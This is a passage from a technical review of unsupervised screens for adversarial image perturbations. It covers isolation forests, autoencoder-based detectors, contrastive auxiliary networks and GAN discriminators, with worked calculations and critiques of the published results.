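The same constant puts the final score on a fixed scale. If $E[h(x)]$ is the average path length over all the trees,

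$$s(x) = 2^{-E[h(x)]/c(256)}$$

Higher scores mean more unusual inputs. An image with an average path length of 6 scores $2^{-6/10.24} \approx 0.67$, and one with an average path length of 12 scores 0.44. An image whose path length equals the expected average of 10.24 scores 0.5.

Building and using the forest takes very little computation. Each tree sorts 256 points through at most eight levels, so building 100 trees takes about 200,000 comparisons, plus a similar number of steps to find the range of each chosen feature. The size of the full training set hardly matters, since each tree uses only its subsample. Scoring an image takes at most eight comparisons per tree, or 800 in total. By contrast, a single convolutional layer with three 3 × 3 filters needs about 83,000 multiplications for a 32 × 32 colour image, and an autoencoder has several layers.

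### Eight values out of 3,072

An isolation forest takes little computation because it checks few of an image's values, but this also weakens it as a screen. A path through one tree depends on at most eight of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values, and the paths through all 100 trees depend on at most 800. An FGSM perturbation changes nearly every value, but most of those changes cannot affect the score.

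The rest seldom have one either. Take an attack with ε = 8/255, or 0.031. At each split, the image goes left or right depending on whether one pixel value is below or above the split value. The attack changes the outcome only if the split value lies between the pixel's old value and its new one. If the feature has a range of 1 in that branch, and the split value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, the chance of this is about 3%. Over eight splits, the chance of at least one change is

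$$1 - (1 - 0.0314)^8 \approx 0.23$$

In about 77 of the 100 trees, then, the attacked image ends up exactly where the original did, with exactly the same path length.

In the other 23 trees the new path may be longer or shorter. An attacker who has never seen the trees cannot favour either, so the differences mostly cancel. Suppose each changed path gains or loses three splits with equal probability. The typical net change is $3\sqrt{23}$, or about 14 splits, which changes the average over 100 trees by 0.14. An image that scored 0.500 would now score about 0.495 or 0.505. The screen could detect this change only if normal images scored within a few thousandths of one another.

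The 3% figure depends on the feature's range, which is often narrower in lower branches because they hold fewer points. With a range of 0.5, a pixel value inside the range has a 6% chance of changing sides of the split, while a value well outside it has none. The calculation also treats the eight splits as independent and assumes they use eight different pixels, each moved by the full ε. Other assumptions would give a figure different from 23%, but the changes would still tend to cancel.

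An isolation forest cannot detect small changes to the black background of an MNIST digit, although a pixel-by-pixel check of an autoencoder's errors can. If a pixel is black in every image used to build the trees, its range is zero, so no tree can split between black and slightly grey. An attacker could brighten all such pixels without changing the image's path through any tree.

Isolation forests also struggle with high-dimensional data in experiments on other kinds of data, though less uniformly. In *CFOF* (2019), a paper that proposes a rival anomaly score, isolation forests gave higher scores to points further from the average when the data had 10 dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, the score was almost independent of that distance. This happens because, when data vary in thousands of independent ways, nearly all points lie at about the same distance from the centre, and random cuts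 isolate them at about the same depth. Photographs are a less extreme case because neighbouring pixels tend to vary together.

In a more modest test, *PIDForest* (2019) added 50 features of pure noise to two medical datasets with 6 features each, and the isolation forest's performance fell by 15% on one and 20% on the other. Only 6 of the 56 features then carried information, so a path of eight splits would use a useful feature less than once on average. The performance of a forest that chose its splits by optimisation fell by only 2% and 13%. However, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (2015), irrelevant features hurt the isolation forest less than they hurt its main competitors, and its lead grew on benchmarks with many irrelevant features.

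The two results are compatible, since they compare the isolation forest with different methods, but neither involves anything like an adversarial attack. A true anomaly in those benchmarks is far from normal on some features, which are hard to find among the noise, whereas an adversarial image is not far from normal on any single value. Pelletier (2024), in *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method*, proves that the method is effective at finding geometrically isolated points. But an attack at ε = 8/255 moves a CIFAR-10 image at most 1.74 in Euclidean distance, while two unrelated photographs that differ by 0.2 per value are 11 apart, so the attack hardly isolates the image from its neighbours.

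### High detection rates on video

In *A Multi-Scale Isolation Forest Approach for Real-Time Detection and Filtering*, Abhulimhen, Begashaw and colleagues (2025) report surprisingly good results for a screen intended for the cameras of self-driving vehicles. They took 10,000 images and attacked each with FGSM at five sizes, from ε = 0.01 to ε = 0.2, using the gradients of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The screen detected 94.3% of the attacks at ε = 0.01 and 99.8% at ε = 0.2, with an AUROC of 0.995. The attacker did not know about the screen, and they tested only FGSM.

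By the calculation above, a perturbation of ε = 0.01 would change only about 8% of the paths in a forest fed raw pixels. Either the calculation is badly wrong or the detection depends on something other than raw pixels.

The paper's summary figures are also inconsistent. It reports a detection rate of 97.5%, a precision of 98.2% (the share of rejected images that were attacked) and an accuracy of 98.7%. On the full set of 50,000 attacked and 10,000 clean images, the first two figures imply about 890 false alarms (a false positive rate of 8.9%) and an accuracy of 96.4%. With the same detection rate and precision, accuracy would be 98.7% only if three in ten test images were attacked.

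A smaller test is easier to check because Abhulimhen and colleagues give all the counts. In a 20-second clip sampled at 10 frames per second, 77 frames were attacked and 122 were clean. The screen flagged all 77 attacked frames and 13 clean ones, so the false positive rate was 13/122, or 10.7%. Their formula gives zero because they swapped the counts for clean and attacked frames.

| Measure on the clip | As published | With attacked frames as positives |
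|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 89.3% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 10.7% |
| Precision | 100% | 85.6% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 93.5% |

Detecting all 77 attacked frames is a strong result. But a false positive rate of 10.7% means about one false alarm per second of clean video, or 3,800 an hour. A car might cope with that if it could wait a tenth of a second for the next frame, but not if every alarm made it brake. The false positive rate is also uncertain, because successive frames of one clip look much alike, so the 122 clean frames amount to far fewer independent tests.

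The system was fast enough to keep up with the clip. On eight processor cores, it handled 120 images per second, 12 times the clip's frame rate. Each image therefore took about 67 milliseconds of one core's time. 800 comparisons take a tiny fraction of that, so nearly all the time must go to other steps, such as reading and preparing the frames.

### The image that a camera does not have

The likeliest explanation for the high detection rates is a statistic that Abhulimhen and colleagues compute for pairs of images. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the pixel values of the two images and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ their averages, it is

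$$\sum (x_1 - \mu_1)^2 - \sum (x_2 - \mu_2)^2$$

Each sum measures an image's total contrast, meaning how much its pixels vary around their average. The statistic is the difference in total contrast between the two images. It does not compare them pixel by pixel, so two different photographs with the same total contrast would give zero.

Abhulimhen and colleagues do not say which two images make a pair, and the answer matters enormously. Suppose that $x_1$ is an attacked frame and $x_2$ is the same frame before the attack. With $\delta$ for the perturbation and $\bar\delta$ for its average, the statistic becomes

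$$2\sum (x_2 - \mu_2)(\delta - \bar\delta) + \sum (\delta - \bar\delta)^2$$

A 224 × 224 colour frame has 150,528 values. If an attack with ε = 0.01 raises about as many of them as it lowers, the second sum is $150{,}528 \times 0.01^2$, or about 15. If the signs of the changes are unrelated to the brightness of the pixels, and pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the first term is typically about 2, positive or negative. A clean frame paired with itself gives exactly zero, so the two cases are easy to tell apart without an isolation forest.

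But a deployed screen receives only the frame the attacker has altered. If the system had a trustworthy copy of the original, it could pass that copy to the classifier instead.

A real system can compare each frame with the previous one. Under the same assumptions, a frame's total contrast is about 9,400, so an attack at ε = 0.01 raises it by 0.16%. A passing lorry or a cloud could easily change it by more than that between frames. At ε = 0.2 the rise would be as much as 64%, which should stand out, but noise that large is also plain to a human viewer. If an attacker perturbs every frame by the same ε, the increases in contrast cancel when neighbouring frames are compared, and only the first attacked frame looks odd.

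The clip gives evidence both for and against the screen having compared neighbouring frames. Twenty seconds at 10 frames per second should yield 200 frames, but the published counts add up to 199, the number of neighbouring pairs among 200 frames. But the screen missed no attacked frames. With 77 attacked frames out of 199, some would normally follow other attacked frames, and a comparison of neighbours should have missed several of those.

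Abhulimhen and colleagues also leave unclear what input the forest received. They mention extracting features from the frames but do not list them. They describe a second detector, a one-class support vector machine, as part of the method in some places and as a possible alternative in others. Their figures may therefore provide little evidence about isolation forests.

*AdvIT*, an earlier video screen, makes better use of the previous frames. It estimates how each part of the picture has moved, uses the estimate to construct imitations of the current frame from earlier ones, and runs the protected model on the real frame and the imitations. If the outputs are inconsistent, the real frame is probably adversarial. *AdvIT* reports detecting more than 95% of adversarial frames, and the comparison uses only images that a camera system would have.

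### Guessing the share of attacks

An isolation forest produces scores, and the user must still choose a threshold for flagging anomalies. Abhulimhen and colleagues used the isolation forest in scikit-learn, a programming library, which has a setting called contamination for the share of the data that the user expects to be anomalous. The software scores the data used to build the forest and sets the threshold so that this share exceeds it. With contamination at 10%, the screen flags about 10% of that data, whether or not it contains any attacks.

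If the data are all clean, this is the same procedure Meng and Chen followed with MagNet, and the setting is the false positive rate the defender is willing to accept. If the data contain attacks, the setting is a guess about how common they are. In the clip, 39% of the 199 frames were attacked. Even if the forest ranked the frames perfectly, a setting of 5% would flag about 10 frames and miss at least 67 attacks, while a setting of 45% would flag 90 frames and produce 13 false alarms.

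Abhulimhen and colleagues report those same numbers. They do not give their setting, so the match may be a coincidence, but it would explain how an AUROC of 0.995 could occur with a false positive rate of 10.7%. The forest could have ranked nearly every attacked frame above nearly every clean one while its threshold was in the wrong place.

Attacked frames make up 39% of the data, which is another problem if the forest trains on them, because the method relies on anomalies being few and different. In the full collection of 60,000 images, the clean ones are the minority. *Distribution and volume based scoring for Isolation Forests* (2023) lists clusters of anomalies, along with high-dimensional data, among the conditions in which the original algorithm performs badly. Separating one frame from a large group of similarly attacked frames takes many splits.

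### Slanted cuts and random networks

Hariri and colleagues proposed the best-known fix, the extended isolation forest, after noticing that the standard forest scores some empty regions as normal. In two dimensions, the standard forest makes only horizontal and vertical cuts. If the data form two clusters, around (0, 10) and (10, 0), the cuts through the clusters also cross each other near (0, 0) and (10, 10). A point there takes many splits to isolate, so the forest scores it as normal even though no data lie nearby.

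Their solution is to cut at random angles. *Function Based Isolation Forest (FuBIF)* (2025) puts both methods in one formula. A point $x$ goes left if

$$v \cdot x - \tau \le 0$$

where $v$ is a random direction of length 1 and $\tau$ is a random value from the range of the data along that direction. In the standard forest $v$ always points along a single feature. In the extended forest it can point anywhere, so one split can combine all the features.

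On the two clusters, this raised the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.999. The gains on real data were smaller, from 0.859 to 0.862 on a mammography dataset with 6 features and from 0.714 to 0.778 on satellite data with 36 features. Hariri and colleagues also report a rise from 0.809 to 0.924 on a forest-cover dataset, but their four figures for it are identical to those for an artificial sine curve, which looks like a copying error. None of their real datasets had more than 36 features.

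*Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) recommends slanted cuts for high-dimensional data whose features depend on each other in complicated ways, as those of images seem to. But a split that combines all 3,072 values isn't ideal for catching a perturbation spread over all of them. Along a random direction, the changes of ±ε mostly cancel, and their typical net size is only ε. Random noise barely moves a linear classifier for the same reason.

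On average, normal images vary about as much along a random direction as they do in a single pixel. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and a roughly bell-shaped distribution, 256 images would span about 1.4. An attack at ε = 8/255 shifts an image along a random direction by 0.025 on average, so it changes a branch about 2% of the time, no better than the 3% for a single pixel. The shift would be 1.74 along a direction aligned with the attack, but a random direction will almost never be close to that one.

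Slanted cuts also need more computation and memory on images. Hariri and colleagues found no appreciable difference in computing time, but with 3,072 features each split needs 3,072 multiplications instead of one comparison. That is about 2.5 million multiplications per image, and the forest has to store up to 78 million numbers for its directions alone. Restricting each direction to a few features reduces both the multiplications and the storage.

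Straight cuts at any angle have trouble isolating an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points. Xu and colleagues' deep isolation forest addresses this by first passing the data through a set of untrained neural networks with random weights, then building ordinary isolation trees on each network's outputs. A straight cut in the output space corresponds to a curved one in the original space, and some of the random networks will happen to move the anomaly away from the ring. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) applies the method to unusual situations on the road.

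Xu and colleagues report that their method significantly improves on the standard and extended forests on tables, graphs and time series, and scales well to many dimensions. They do not list images or adversarial examples among their tests, and there is little reason to expect the same gains there. The first layer of a random network computes random weighted sums of its inputs, in which most of a ±ε perturbation cancels. The attacker designed the perturbation to grow through the classifier's trained layers, and untrained layers have no particular tendency to amplify it.

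Cao and colleagues warn that applying isolation methods directly to unstructured data such as images may not be appropriate. The image detectors in their survey process images with a neural network before using the forest, and in *Nowhere to Hide*, Liu and colleagues reduce each image to two numbers, which they then give to the forest.

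## An autoencoder and an isolation forest combined

An isolation forest does poorly on 3,072 raw pixel values but can do well on two or three informative numbers. In *A lightweight unsupervised adversarial detector based on autoencoder and isolation forest*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) get two such numbers from a small autoencoder and train the forest on those alone. They released the design and its test results as a preprint in 2022.

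### Error for large changes, prediction for small ones

The first number is the mean squared error between an image and its copy. The second is a divergence between the classifier's outputs on the two, as in MagNet's second kind of detector. On CIFAR-10 it is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With $P$ for the class probabilities on the image and $Q$ for those on the copy, this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

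Liu and colleagues found this less useful with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For ImageNet, the second number is 1 if the copy and the image get different labels and 0 if they get the same label.

Large perturbations raise the autoencoder's reconstruction error. FGSM perturbations at ε = 0.1 had a mean squared size of 0.0095, about 19 times the average error on normal CIFAR-10 images, and PGD perturbations had a mean squared size of 0.0047, about 9 times that average. Unless the autoencoder reproduces most of such a perturbation, the error is far outside the normal range. The CW perturbations were far too small to detect with any threshold on the error.

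But a CW attack at a low confidence setting stops as soon as the wrong class has a narrow lead, so removing a little of the perturbation can restore the right answer. If there are two classes, and the wrong one leads by 1.5 logits on the attacked image while the right one leads by 3 on the copy, the divergence is 2.0. For a normal image where the lead falls from 5 logits to 4, it is 0.005.

The divergence is much less useful against PGD, which keeps raising the loss long after the classifier has begun to misclassify the image. The classifier can then give the wrong class a much higher probability than any other on both the image and the autoencoder's copy, so the two sets of probabilities hardly differ.

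The only ablation in the preprint is a pair of scatter plots. PGD images at ε = 0.1 lie well away from normal images on reconstruction error but overlap with them on divergence. The reverse is true for CW images. The plots support the explanation but don't give the detection rate that either measure would achieve alone.

### Why a forest can use them

An attack changes thousands of pixel values slightly, so most random splits on individual pixels fail to separate the attacked image from normal ones. The reconstruction error combines these small changes into one value, which can change a lot. If an image's error exceeds every error in the training sample, every split on that feature sends the image to the high side, along with the few normal images that the autoencoder reconstructed worst. That branch soon runs out of training points, so the image's path is short. With only two features, about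 half of the splits in each tree use the reconstruction error.

The problem is now simple enough that two ordinary thresholds might do nearly as well as the forest, which Liu and colleagues describe as learning a bound on each number. The forest also flags unusually low values, so it may reject a picture of clear sky because the autoencoder copied it with unusually little error.

### Detection and false alarms

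The attackers had full access to the classifiers, a DenseNet for CIFAR-10 and a VGG-19 for ImageNet, but did not know about the screen. Each range in the table covers several attack strengths, with ε from 0.1 to 0.3 for the first three attacks and confidence from 0 to 1.5 for CW. The false positive rates were calculated from the published precision.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 detected | CIFAR-10 false positives | ImageNet detected | ImageNet false positives |
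|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 10–11% | 100% | 28% |
| Iterated FGSM | 100% | 10–11% | 64–66% | about 28% |
| PGD | 100% | 10–11% | 98–100% | 28% |
| DeepFool | 83% | 10% | 61% | about 28% |
| CW | 79–85% | 11% | 60–84% | 46% |

The detection rates make the ImageNet results look much better than they are. Against CW at confidence 0, the screen caught 42 of 50 attacked images with a precision of 64.6%, so it must have rejected 65 images in all, including 23 of the 50 normal ones. At confidence 1.5, it caught 60% of attacked images while apparently rejecting 46% of normal ones, which is not much better than guessing.

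Liu and colleagues blame the high resolution of the images. The second number, which is only a yes or no, may also contribute, because VGG-19 classifies only about 71% of ImageNet photographs correctly and slight blurring could easily change its answer on a normal photograph.

The CIFAR-10 results are good, but they come from only 100 normal images. Ten rejections out of 100 are compatible with an underlying false positive rate anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The main tests also leave out medium-sized perturbations. DeepFool and CW changes had average lengths of 0.23 or less, while those from the other attacks averaged 3.2 or more. An attack at ε = 8/255 falls in between, with a length of at most 1.74, and MagNet was weakest at intermediate strengths.

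A separate comparison with other detectors gives 100% detection of FGSM, iterated FGSM and PGD at 8/255 and 16/255. This is possible because a perturbation at 8/255 can add up to 0.001 to the error, about twice the normal average. But the margin is small, so the detector could miss attacks on images that are easy to copy, or attacks where the autoencoder copies part of the perturbation.

The size of the code does little to prevent such copying. The autoencoder has 40,451 parameters, which exactly matches three layers of 3 × 3 filters with 64 channels between layers. If the pooling layer halves the width and height, as is usual, the code holds 16,384 numbers, more than five times as many as the image.

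The test conditions differed between detectors. The rivals' figures match those of Aldahdooh and colleagues, who attacked an eight-layer network with 89% accuracy, not a DenseNet with 95%. MagNet's threshold in those tests was also much stricter, with a false positive rate below 1%. The fairest comparison is with neural-network invariant checking (NIC), which fits one-class support vector machines to the classifier's layers and, like the two-number screen, rejected 10% of normal images. NIC detected 81.5% of attacks on average. The two-number screen's figures average 94.6%, although the published average is 95.57% in one place and 95.70% in another. Both detected all PGD images. Much of the difference comes from FGSM images; NIC detected 44% of these at 8/255 and 58% at 16/255.

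The two trained models take up 503 kilobytes. Checking one CIFAR-10 image takes 0.197 seconds, of which the forest accounts for 0.0003 seconds. That is about five images per second, half the frame rate of the video clip in the previous section. The autoencoder needs only about 13 million multiplications per image, so most of the time is probably spent running the classifier or on software overhead.

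### Autoencoders on the hidden layers

Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, put their autoencoders on the classifier's hidden layers because a small perturbation can grow as it passes through the network. Their argument uses the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If each of four blocks of layers can double a change, the four together can multiply it by up to 16. They treat this product as roughly the constant of the whole network. It is only an upper limit, because the direction that one block stretches most may not be the one that the next block stretches most. But attackers look for directions in which the change keeps growing.

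Wójcik and colleagues placed an autoencoder at the end of each group of blocks in a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet, leaving the classifiers unchanged. Each autoencoder compresses a layer's output into a code of 64 numbers. Training also pushes the codes of normal images towards a standard bell-shaped distribution, so an image whose code has an unusually large Euclidean length may be adversarial. The screen passes the reconstruction error and code length from every autoencoder to an isolation forest trained only on normal images. The DenseNet has four autoencoders, so its forest receives eight numbers per image.

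In the classifier, FGSM images tended to stand out in early layers, while DeepFool, CW and PGD images often looked normal until the last layer. In the autoencoder that Cintas and colleagues tested, adversarial images stood out less in deeper layers. This difference makes sense because the attacker designs the perturbation to change the classifier's output, not the autoencoder's code.

### What labelled attacks add

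Wójcik and colleagues also trained a support vector machine (SVM) on labelled normal and attacked images, using 10% of the test set, to see how much the forest was missing. The table gives AUROCs averaged over both classifiers and three datasets: CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100. The first two columns of figures use the same inputs.

| Attack | SVM, both numbers | Forest, both numbers | Forest, errors only | Forest, code lengths only |
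|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.998 | 0.941 | 0.949 | 0.766 |
| Iterated FGSM | 0.994 | 0.930 | 0.918 | 0.822 |
| PGD | 0.964 | 0.845 | 0.804 | 0.777 |
| CW | 0.944 | 0.754 | 0.765 | 0.594 |
| DeepFool | 0.896 | 0.749 | 0.759 | 0.572 |

The SVM's AUROC of 0.944 against CW means that the errors and code lengths contain most of the information needed to detect the attack. The forest reaches only 0.754 because it cannot learn which layers matter, so it splits on useless numbers as often as on useful ones.

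This hurts the forest in the last three columns, where adding the code lengths to the errors slightly lowers its AUROC against FGSM, CW and DeepFool. With labels, the same addition raises AUROC from 0.896 to 0.944 against CW and from 0.853 to 0.896 against DeepFool. Wójcik and colleagues did not give the forest the full codes, because the one-class methods they examined did poorly with that many features.

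Some of the gap also arose because the SVM was trained on the same kind of attack it was tested on. When it was trained on FGSM alone, using the full codes, its average AUROC was 0.914 against CW but only 0.792 against DeepFool, not much better than the forest. The test also counted images with random noise as normal. Unlike the forest, the SVM had been trained on noisy images labelled normal, so the forest may have scored lower because it rated harmless noise as unusual.

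More steps made PGD easier to detect, at least for the ResNet on CIFAR-10. Wójcik and colleagues leave the full explanation to future work, but the extra steps may keep pushing the hidden-layer activations further from normal after the classifier has already misclassified the input. An attacker who doesn't know about the screen can therefore make an attack easier to detect by strengthening it against the classifier.

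The method also needs fairly little computation. Odds-testing, another unsupervised test, needs 256 passes through the classifier per image, whereas Wójcik and colleagues say that all their encoders together take less time than one pass. Their comparison leaves out the decoders, which are about as large and are also needed to compute the reconstruction error. Odds-testing was better against PGD, with AUROCs from 0.94 to 0.99, but reached only 0.38 to 0.65 against FGSM.

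### Contrastive auxiliary networks

A more recent detector, U-CAN, represents the hidden layers differently (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025, *Pulling Back the Curtain*). U-CAN, short for unsupervised detection via contrastive auxiliary networks, attaches a small network to each of several layers of a frozen classifier. Each network turns its layer's output into a vector of length 1, a point on a sphere. Training pulls the points for each class towards a centre and pushes them away from the centres of other classes. The method needs class labels for normal images but no adversarial examples.

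The training loss, ArcFace, comes from face recognition. If $\theta_j$ is the angle between an image's point and the centre of class $j$, and $y$ is the correct class, training maximises

$$\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

where $s$ is a scale factor and $m$ is a margin. Suppose an image lies 60 degrees from its own centre and 80 from the nearest other one. With a margin of 30 degrees, the loss treats the first angle as 90, so training keeps pulling the image inwards even though it is already on the right side. The hope is that an adversarial example will then stand out in the gaps between tight clusters.

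U-CAN only supplies the vectors, so it needs an existing detector to evaluate them. Mizrahi and colleagues tried two detectors. Deep k-nearest neighbours (DKNN) compares an image's hidden layers with those of stored normal images. Deep neural rejection (DNR) trains SVMs on several layers and rejects an image when their combined output fits no class well. The baselines were the same two detectors without U-CAN, and feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on simplified copies.

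They tested three classifiers (a ResNet-50, a VGG-16 and a vision transformer) on CIFAR-10, a set of mammal photographs and six classes from ImageNet. The attacks included AutoAttack, which combines several methods and is harder for a classifier to withstand than PGD alone. The table gives F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate) at ε = 8/255, averaged over the nine combinations of classifier and dataset.

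| Detector | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 0.844 | 0.909 | 0.705 | 0.690 |
| DKNN | 0.728 | 0.864 | 0.807 | 0.787 |
| DNR | 0.689 | 0.783 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| U-CAN with DKNN | 0.769 | 0.917 | 0.866 | 0.836 |
| U-CAN with DNR | 0.797 | 0.951 | 0.883 | 0.858 |

These F1 scores make detection look better than it is. If half of the test images are attacked, a screen that rejects everything has a precision of 0.5 and a detection rate of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.667. Many of DNR's individual scores are between 0.66 and 0.67, so in those cases it probably could not tell attacked images from normal ones. This fits the tests by Aldahdooh and colleagues, where DNR caught 11% of PGD images on CIFAR-10 while rejecting 10% of normal ones.

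U-CAN helped most where DNR had performed poorly. On the ImageNet classes with the vision transformer, it raised DNR's score against AutoAttack from 0.664 to 0.954, but with VGG-16 it lowered the score from 0.980 to 0.815. The averages improved because U-CAN raised the poor scores, though it lowered some of the best ones. Doubling ε to 16/255 barely changed U-CAN's results with DNR, except against FGSM, where F1 rose to 0.846.

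Mizrahi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 for each combination of attack, classifier and dataset. A defender can't do this without examples of the attack, so their evaluation was supervised even though the detector is unsupervised. An F1 of 0.858 could also mean many false alarms. If precision and detection rate were both 0.858, the screen would reject about 14% of normal images.

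The choice of threshold may partly explain why results for feature squeezing differ so much. It scored between 0.79 and 0.95 against PGD on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but Aldahdooh and colleagues, who also used a different classifier, found that it caught only 8% of such images at a false positive rate of 5%. U-CAN's baselines included neither an autoencoder nor an isolation forest, so it is hard to say whether U-CAN would beat the two-number screen.

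Mizrahi and colleagues list U-CAN's long training time as a limitation. The classifiers took 250 passes through the data, and the auxiliary networks took up to 1,500.

The attackers in all three sets of experiments were uninformed, including those who used AutoAttack, so none of them tried to keep reconstruction errors low or hidden-layer activations normal. *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors from one classifier to another, notes that attackers who adapt to a detector can often bypass it, and its final tests use attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector at once.

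## GAN discriminators with and without class labels

Autoencoders and isolation forests train only on normal data, whereas a GAN also generates abnormal examples to train on. Its generator network produces fake images, and its discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. After training, a defender can keep the discriminator as a screen and reject any image that it rates as probably fake. Screening an image takes a single pass through the discriminator. But the fakes are not adversarial examples, so a discriminator that detects them well may still miss attacks.

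### The game and the best discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator's output $D(x)$ is the probability that an image $x$ came from the training data rather than the generator. Training sets the two networks against each other over a single quantity:

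$$V = \underset{\text{real images } x}{\text{average}}\ \log D(x) \;+\; \underset{\text{random } z}{\text{average}}\ \log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)$$

The discriminator raises this quantity by outputting values near 1 for real images and near 0 for fakes. The generator lowers it by producing fakes that the discriminator classifies as real. Training alternates between the two networks, usually with one step each.

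For a fixed generator, simple calculus gives the best possible discriminator. At some image $x$, let $a$ be the density of real images, $p_{\text{data}}(x)$, and $b$ the density of generated ones, $p_g(x)$. An output of $y$ at that image contributes $a\log y + b\log(1-y)$ to the total. The derivative, $a/y - b/(1-y)$, is zero when $y = a/(a+b)$, so

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

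If images like $x$ are three times as common in the real data as among the fakes, the best output is 0.75.

This formula implies a problem for screening. If the generator is perfect, $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$ and the best discriminator outputs ½ for every real image, whether typical or odd. *Anomaly Detection via Minimum Likelihood Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) describes how detection changes during training. The first fakes are almost random noise, and the discriminator learns a loose boundary far from the normal data. The boundary tightens as the fakes improve, but near the end of training the output drifts towards ½ and detection gets worse. Ngo, Winarto and colleagues (2019), in *Fence GAN*, therefore changed the training loss so that the generated samples settle around the edge of the real data instead of overlapping it.

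Han, Chen and Liu (2020), in *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection*, point out that discriminators are more useful in practice than the ½ result suggests. They explain that generators keep making faulty images, such as shirts with asymmetrical sleeves, and the discriminator learns to give low scores to these and similar anomalies.

A GAN discriminator separates real data from the output of one particular generator. An adversarial example is a real photograph with a faint pattern added, and GAN training doesn't reward the discriminator for noticing that pattern unless the generator happens to make similar ones. *Anomaly detection with Wasserstein GAN* (Haloui, Sen Gupta and Feuillard, 2018) quotes Goodfellow's warning that the discriminator "is not a generalized detector of weird things".

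If adversarial examples lie off the manifold of natural images, the formula doesn't apply to most of them. Where neither real nor generated images occur, $a$ and $b$ are both zero, so training doesn't constrain the discriminator's output, and the number it produces is an extrapolation. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN* (Santhanam and Grnarova, 2018) trained a GAN on two clusters of points and found that the discriminator apparently gave high scores to regions where it had never received a real or generated sample.

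A discriminator can also give low scores to normal inputs. Haloui and colleagues trained an ordinary GAN on points from seven clusters, and its generator collapsed onto one of them. If the clusters are equally common and the generator matches that cluster's distribution exactly, the best discriminator gives real points in that cluster a score of $\tfrac17/(\tfrac17+1)$, or 0.125, and real points in the other six a score of 1. A threshold of 0.5 would then reject a seventh of the normal data because the generator produces too many points in that cluster.

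### Discriminators that know nothing of classes

Santhanam and Grnarova nevertheless got encouraging results with an unmodified discriminator. They trained GANs on clean images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, then scored images attacked with FGSM, PGD and three other methods. On all four datasets, attacked images tended to score lower than clean ones, and the attacks that harmed the classifier most tended to produce the lowest scores. On SVHN, the average scores of clean and FGSM images already differed early in training, when the generator still produced poor images.

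This is evidence that the discriminator often extrapolates in the right direction. But Santhanam and Grnarova plot the distributions of scores without giving detection rates or AUROCs, so their results don't show how well it would work as a screen. Some real CIFAR-10 images also scored low. They suggest using the average score of a set of attacked images as the threshold, which would let about half of the attacks pass if the scores are roughly symmetrical. Setting this threshold requires attacked images, although training the discriminator does not.

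Smutny (2025), in *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators*, trained a separate discriminator on 1,000 images of each MNIST digit. The discriminators were meant to check images collected for training a classifier, but the test is much the same as for a screen. With the threshold at its default of zero, they were poor at detecting perturbations smaller than about ε = 0.1. With the threshold at the average score of clean images, they detected every perturbed image once ε reached 0.2 or 0.3.

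That 100% comes from a threshold at the average clean score, which also rejects roughly half of all clean images. Smutny argues that false alarms do little harm here, since a person can review the rejected images before training, but a screen in front of a working classifier could not reject half its inputs.

The same discriminators were better at detecting a wrong digit. Most of them gave clearly lower scores to most digits they had not been trained on, so a developer could catch a 7 labelled as a 0. The discriminator for 4 was an exception and gave higher scores to 1s and 9s than to 4s. A wrong digit differs from the right one by nearly the full range of brightness at many pixels, whereas a perturbation of 0.1 changes each pixel by a tenth of that range.

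### Checking the image against the predicted class

An attack that fools the classifier produces an image with the wrong label. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, built a screen for this error using an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), whose generator receives a class label along with the random numbers. Its discriminator outputs $D(x)$, the probability that the image is real, and $p_D(c\,|\,x)$, the probability that it belongs to class $c$. Training rewards both networks when the class output is correct, so the generator has to make images recognisable as the requested class.

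Let $\hat c$ be the class that the protected classifier has chosen for an image. Wang and colleagues compute three scores:

$$S_R = D(x), \qquad S_C = p_D(\hat c\,|\,x), \qquad S_g = \min_z \|x-G(z\,|\,\hat c)\|^2$$

$S_R$ is low for an image that looks fake, and $S_C$ is low for one that does not look like the predicted class. $S_g$ is the reconstruction error between the image and the closest copy that the generator makes when set to produce class $\hat c$. The screen finds this copy by searching over the generator's random input numbers. A high $S_g$ means that even the closest copy is poor.

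Their main detector adds the logarithms of the discriminator's two outputs and rejects an image when the sum is too low:

$$S_d = \log D(x) + \log p_D(\hat c\,|\,x)$$

Suppose a clean photograph of a cat has $D(x) = 0.60$ and the discriminator gives "cat" a probability of 0.95. The image's score is −0.56. An attack then makes the classifier label the image "dog", while $D(x)$ falls to 0.55 and the discriminator gives "dog" a probability of 0.02. The score is now −4.51. Only 0.09 of the 3.95 drop comes from the image looking less real.

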